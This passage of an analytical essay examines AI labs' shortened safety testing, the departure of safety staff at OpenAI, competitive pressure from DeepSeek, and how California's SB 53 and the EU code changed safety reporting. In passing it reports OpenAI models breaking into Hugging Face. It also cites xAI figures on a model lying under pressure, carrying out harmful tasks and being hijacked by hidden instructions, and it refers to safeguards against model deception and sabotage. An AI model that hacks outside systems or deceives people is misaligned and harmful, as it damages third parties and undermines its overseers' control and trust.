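The best evidence would come from running the slow tests on several models that had passed the quick ones, and counting the dangerous abilities the quick tests missed. In its framework, OpenAI promises occasional "deep dives" by experts for roughly this purpose. OpenAI would answer the Financial Times' sources better by publishing the comparison than by repeating that its methods are rigorous.

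Automation does not explain the missing reports. A company that runs automated tests throughout training has its results ready by launch day, so its reports should come out sooner. OpenAI published a safety report for o3 at launch but released GPT-4.1 without one.

### OpenAI's loss of safety staff

OpenAI lost or reassigned many of its senior safety staff in the year before o3. Obsolete and the technology news site TNW reported most of these changes.

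- **May 2024:** Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave. OpenAI dissolves their Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people and to which it had pledged 20% of its computing power.
- **July 2024:** OpenAI moves Aleksander Mądry out of his post as head of Preparedness, the team responsible for catastrophic risks. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela takes over.
- **August 2024:** John Schulman, a co-founder who led work on alignment, leaves for Anthropic.
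- **October 2024:** Miles Brundage, who advised on preparing for much more capable AI, resigns, and OpenAI disbands his team. Meyer (2024) covered the resignation in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*.
- **November 2024:** Lilian Weng, who led safety work, leaves.
- **January 2025:** Fortune (2025) reports the departure of the safety researcher Steven Adler, eight days after R1.
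- **March 2025:** Candela steps down from Preparedness to work on AI for healthcare.

Departures of safety staff could leave fewer people to run tests and fewer senior people able to insist on a delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people there had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most economically valuable work), and that about 16 remained in August 2024. OpenAI responded that it was "proud of our track record".

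The researchers in Kokotajlo's figures mainly studied how to control future systems, so the figures do not show that OpenAI lost half its testers. Kokotajlo had also left the company himself four months earlier. The losses may still have affected testing indirectly because, according to Goldman, such researchers had developed some of the most effective ways to control existing models.

Another former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised." A company like that could break a promise to test fine-tuned models without anyone deciding to. This is speculative, but it fits the fine-tuning complaint better than rivalry alone does.

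Candela's move came around the time METR began testing o3. OpenAI did not announce it, and he disclosed it three weeks later. The company said he had helped prepare the new framework, that its Safety Advisory Group now handled all safety governance, and that several teams shared the preparedness work. No public evidence shows that the change shortened a test.

Reorganisations are hard to judge from outside. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this but did not dispute that senior specialists in other teams now ran the work, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). TNW pointed out that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, and that specialists may do better beside the people who build the models. Within weeks of the reported change, OpenAI slowed development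 of a model because of its hacking ability.

The loss of staff can explain lapses only at OpenAI, and not the earliest ones, because GPT-4o's single week of tests came before almost all of these departures. The departures were also partly a result of the same pressure to release products. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike left complaining that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His departure left one fewer senior person to resist that pressure.

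### How DeepSeek could have added to the pressure

When Brundage resigned in October 2024, he argued for cooperating with China on AI safety and warned that a "zero-sum mentality increases the likelihood of corner-cutting on safety". Three months later, R1 gave American companies a Chinese rival to worry about. By then OpenAI already faced strong American competitors, tended to keep its final tests short, and had lost several people who might have objected. Even a modest shock could then have moved a launch forward by a few weeks, and testers would have had little time to spare.

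After DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman promised to bring OpenAI's releases forward. That fits this account, and so does the lack of a clear increase in lapses after January.

R1 may also have contributed to the lapses by changing the politics of AI safety. When Vance spoke three weeks after its release, many people believed China had caught up, which probably made it easier to argue that safety rules were holding American companies back. R1 can't have prompted the repeal of Biden's order, which happened the day R1 came out.

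If the pressures combined in this way, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the lapses DeepSeek caused. Suppose OpenAI would have given o3's testers another month if it had faced only one of Google and DeepSeek. Then the short test required pressure from both. Other lapses are easier to separate from DeepSeek. xAI was already releasing models without safety reports before R1, and OpenAI's decision about GPT-4.1 depended on how it defined a frontier model, which had no obvious connection with DeepSeek.

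### What OpenAI's staff said in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI staff told WIRED that pressure to ship products still crowded out safety work. The article followed an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. By then R1 was a year and a half old, and OpenAI's most pressing competitor was Anthropic, another American company. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI.

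A month later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. This closely resembles what the Financial Times' sources described in April 2025, although the two employees were worried more about security during the tests than about the length of the tests.

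David Robinson's account covers both periods. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years, so he had worked there since about spring 2023, long before R1. He wrote that the company's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) quotes his phrase "perpetual sprints", and he told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

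Robinson blamed a lasting culture, which fits the lapses of 2024 better than an explanation that begins with R1. But "culture" is a vague explanation, and years of competition could have produced the culture he described. People who resign in protest are also likely to be more critical than those who stay.

Some employees who stayed at OpenAI were worried too. 394 of them signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after the company fired them. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Since he asked the whole industry to slow down, he may well think that OpenAI can't easily do so alone.

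## What changed once the law required safety reports

Companies faced little beyond bad press for breaking a voluntary promise, which may partly explain the lapses of spring 2025. Two laws now allow a rough test of this explanation. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI began on 2 August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The best-documented releases of 2026 all had safety reports, and critics turned to what the reports left out. But some companies had improved before they could face penalties under either law, and neither law sets a minimum time for testing.

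### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not a rival's model is better. That total includes later fine-tuning and the training of any older model the model builds on. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of companies under the same control, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

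A large developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outsiders took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card with this information is enough. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore comply without publishing its results on bias, factual errors or flattery.

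The developer must also publish its safety framework, follow it, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It can black out trade secrets and sensitive security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut this maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. At its 2026 revenue rate of about $40 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million roughly every 13 minutes. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish a basic report, but they don't appear in the penalty clause.

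### The EU's rules and code of practice

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, poses this risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to PPC Land's *EU publishes final general purpose AI code of practice*, enforcement starts one to two years after the duties take effect, depending on the model.

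Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) says independent experts prepared it. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a detailed report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report contains all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and a description of the access testers had. A company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it immediately explains why it considers the risks acceptable and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith.

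The code also requires testers to be able to get as much out of the model as a likely misuser could, and fine-tuning is one of the suggested methods. OpenAI had dropped its general promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models in April 2025. Companies must include independent outsiders in the testing unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. SB 53 only requires a company to disclose how much outsiders were involved.

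The public is entitled to much less. A signatory must publish a summary of its report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the code sets no deadline. Georgetown University's CSET judged that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". This is fair for the testing rules, but OpenAI's card for o3 already gave readers more than the code guarantees.

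### How the laws would have applied in spring 2025

Neither law was in force when the disputed models came out. If both had been, most of the arguments about "frontier" models and previews would have gone differently.

| Release | Under SB 53 | Under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations | Probably covered, but perhaps without a public summary |
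| Gemini 2.5 Pro (first preview) | Same threshold; if covered, report due on 25 March | Almost certainly covered; report due to the AI Office on 25 March, or 15 April with an extension |
| Grok 3 | Probably covered; report due on 17 February | Almost certainly covered; report due to the AI Office at launch |

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing power it used for GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell whether California's law would have applied. OpenAI could no longer have relied on o3 being the more intelligent model, only on a number that nobody else could check. (Lawmakers seem to have seen the difficulty, since they told a state agency to consider outside verifiability when it recommends changes to the definitions.)

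Johannes Heidecke's defence of GPT-4.1 might have worked in Europe, where the code waives the public summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, a model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant benchmarks than an accepted older model, and it must have no known differences, including in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. OpenAI would have had to make that case to the AI Office, and GPT-4.1's weak resistance to published jailbreaks would have made that harder.

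Google would have had more trouble. SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to others for use, whatever the release is called. The law exempts access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model, and Google did say that it used experimental releases to collect feedback. But it would be hard to argue that this was the main purpose of giving the model to hundreds of millions of people. Google's first card came out 16 business days after the release, one day beyond even the EU's extended limit, and it lacked the dangerous-capability results.

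Grok 3 is the most likely of the three to have crossed California's threshold, since xAI advertised the enormous computing power used to train it. xAI would probably also have counted as a large developer, because Elon Musk controlled both xAI and the social network X.

### xAI's documents from December 2025

Two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that it said complied with the law. The framework kept the two numerical limits from August, on lying and on answers to restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI was less firm about openness, saying only that it "may publish" items such as benchmark results.

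xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, looks like a document written with the law in mind. It has entries for supported languages, output modalities, and intended uses and restrictions, all of which SB 53 lists. But it omits the release date, which is also on the list, and it describes the model as already available to the public "as of writing". If Grok 4.20 was above the threshold and xAI had published nothing earlier, the report was late.

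According to the card, Grok 4.20 lied less than Grok 4 under pressure (27% against 43%), but it carried out 30% of harmful tasks when it could take actions, up from 14%. Attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. xAI reported results for the final version unless it stated otherwise, but its outside testers had only an early version. xAI did not publish their names or findings.

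In its next framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI adopted much of the EU code's vocabulary and made evaluation "a precondition for release". However, the sections on risk no longer name any benchmark or set any numerical limit. Under SB 53 a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so setting a precise limit now carries legal risk, and companies have an incentive to promise less. When xAI released a coding model that exceeded its limit on lying in August 2025, it faced no legal consequences, but a similar release could now bring a fine. xAI may have had other reasons for removing the numbers, and it may still give the numbers to the AI Office privately.

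### The alleged violations by OpenAI

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation, over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not applied them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

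OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy. OpenAI's reading may well be what it originally meant, but it clarified the rule in the model's safety report. It should have done so before the rule applied to a product it wanted to release.

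The second dispute was about missing results. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework for SB 53 and the EU code, with three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then assigned no tiers to GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied and said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

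That answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had published a rating for Astra under the older framework. It is weaker for loss of control, which the older framework does not rate. OpenAI kept some discretion by promising to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and by calling most of those for loss of control exploratory. But it also wrote that it estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, and SB 53 requires a summary of such assessments.

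Both complaints were about existing reports, whereas a year earlier critics of Google and xAI had complained that reports were missing. OpenAI had published a system card even for the GPT-5.6 preview.

California is not known to have fined anyone under the law. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny investigations. In September 2026 the office subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The break-in exposed a gap in SB 53, which requires a public report only when a company deploys a model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to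 toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to extend the law to models still in training.

### Whether the laws caused the improvement

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of how prompt and complete safety reports were in 2025 and 2026, so the evidence comes from individual cases. They suggest that the laws helped more by making lapses easy to identify than by making them expensive.

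The timing doesn't settle whether the laws prompted these improvements. xAI published its first model card on 20 August 2025, more than four months before SB 53 took effect. But the company had reason to expect the law. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the reporting duty on 9 July, the day xAI released Grok 4, and the EU's duties began on 2 August. Public criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic that July could equally explain the card. Google began improving earlier, adding the missing results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April.

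California's fines are too small to explain much of the improvement in safety reporting. The EU's are large enough, since 3% of OpenAI's revenue would be about $1.2 billion, but the EU could not impose them until August 2026, after most of the improvement. SB 53 did make violations harder to deny. Google could plausibly deny having broken its voluntary promises, but a company that publishes its safety report a month after launch can't easily deny having broken SB 53.

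A legal duty is easier for a company to follow because it also binds the company's rivals. Anthropic had proposed requiring developers to publish a system card when they deploy a model, which Anthropic already did. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to SB 53, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring them.

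Some safety reports still come out late. Meta published its long report on Muse Spark about a week after releasing the model in April 2026. That may have been legal if Meta published a summary at launch or if the model was below the law's threshold.

Companies failed to publish safety reports less often after the law required them, but outside testers, whose time the law does not protect, still often had only about a week. This contrast is the best evidence that the law mattered, but it isn't conclusive. Publishing results is much easier than delaying a launch, so companies under public pressure would probably have improved their reporting first even without the law.

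### A minimum testing period

SB 53 does not specify how long tests should last. A company could comply by giving outsiders one day with a model and disclosing that they took part. The EU code requires enough time to design, run and analyse the tests competently, and gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most tests. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially new systems. Few known evaluations have had close to that much time. The longest recent one in miclchen's list is for GPT-5, which METR received on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release. METR had 20 business days if it kept its access until the release, but it is unclear whether it did.

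Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, has proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI in a post linked from the Cognitive Revolution podcast page *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. If rivalry shortens tests, a minimum that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage of testing for longer than a rival does.

Deciding when the testing period starts is difficult. If it starts with an early checkpoint, a company can comply while still changing the model, as OpenAI did with o1. If it starts with the final version, even a small correction could restart it, and companies might put off useful safety fixes to avoid the delay. A workable rule would probably require a full period for major new models and a shorter one for later changes that repeated tests show to be minor. It would also have to guarantee testers adequate access to the model.

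The US government has tried a weaker, voluntary approach. A 2026 order asks developers to give the government access to certain models for "up to 30 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*.
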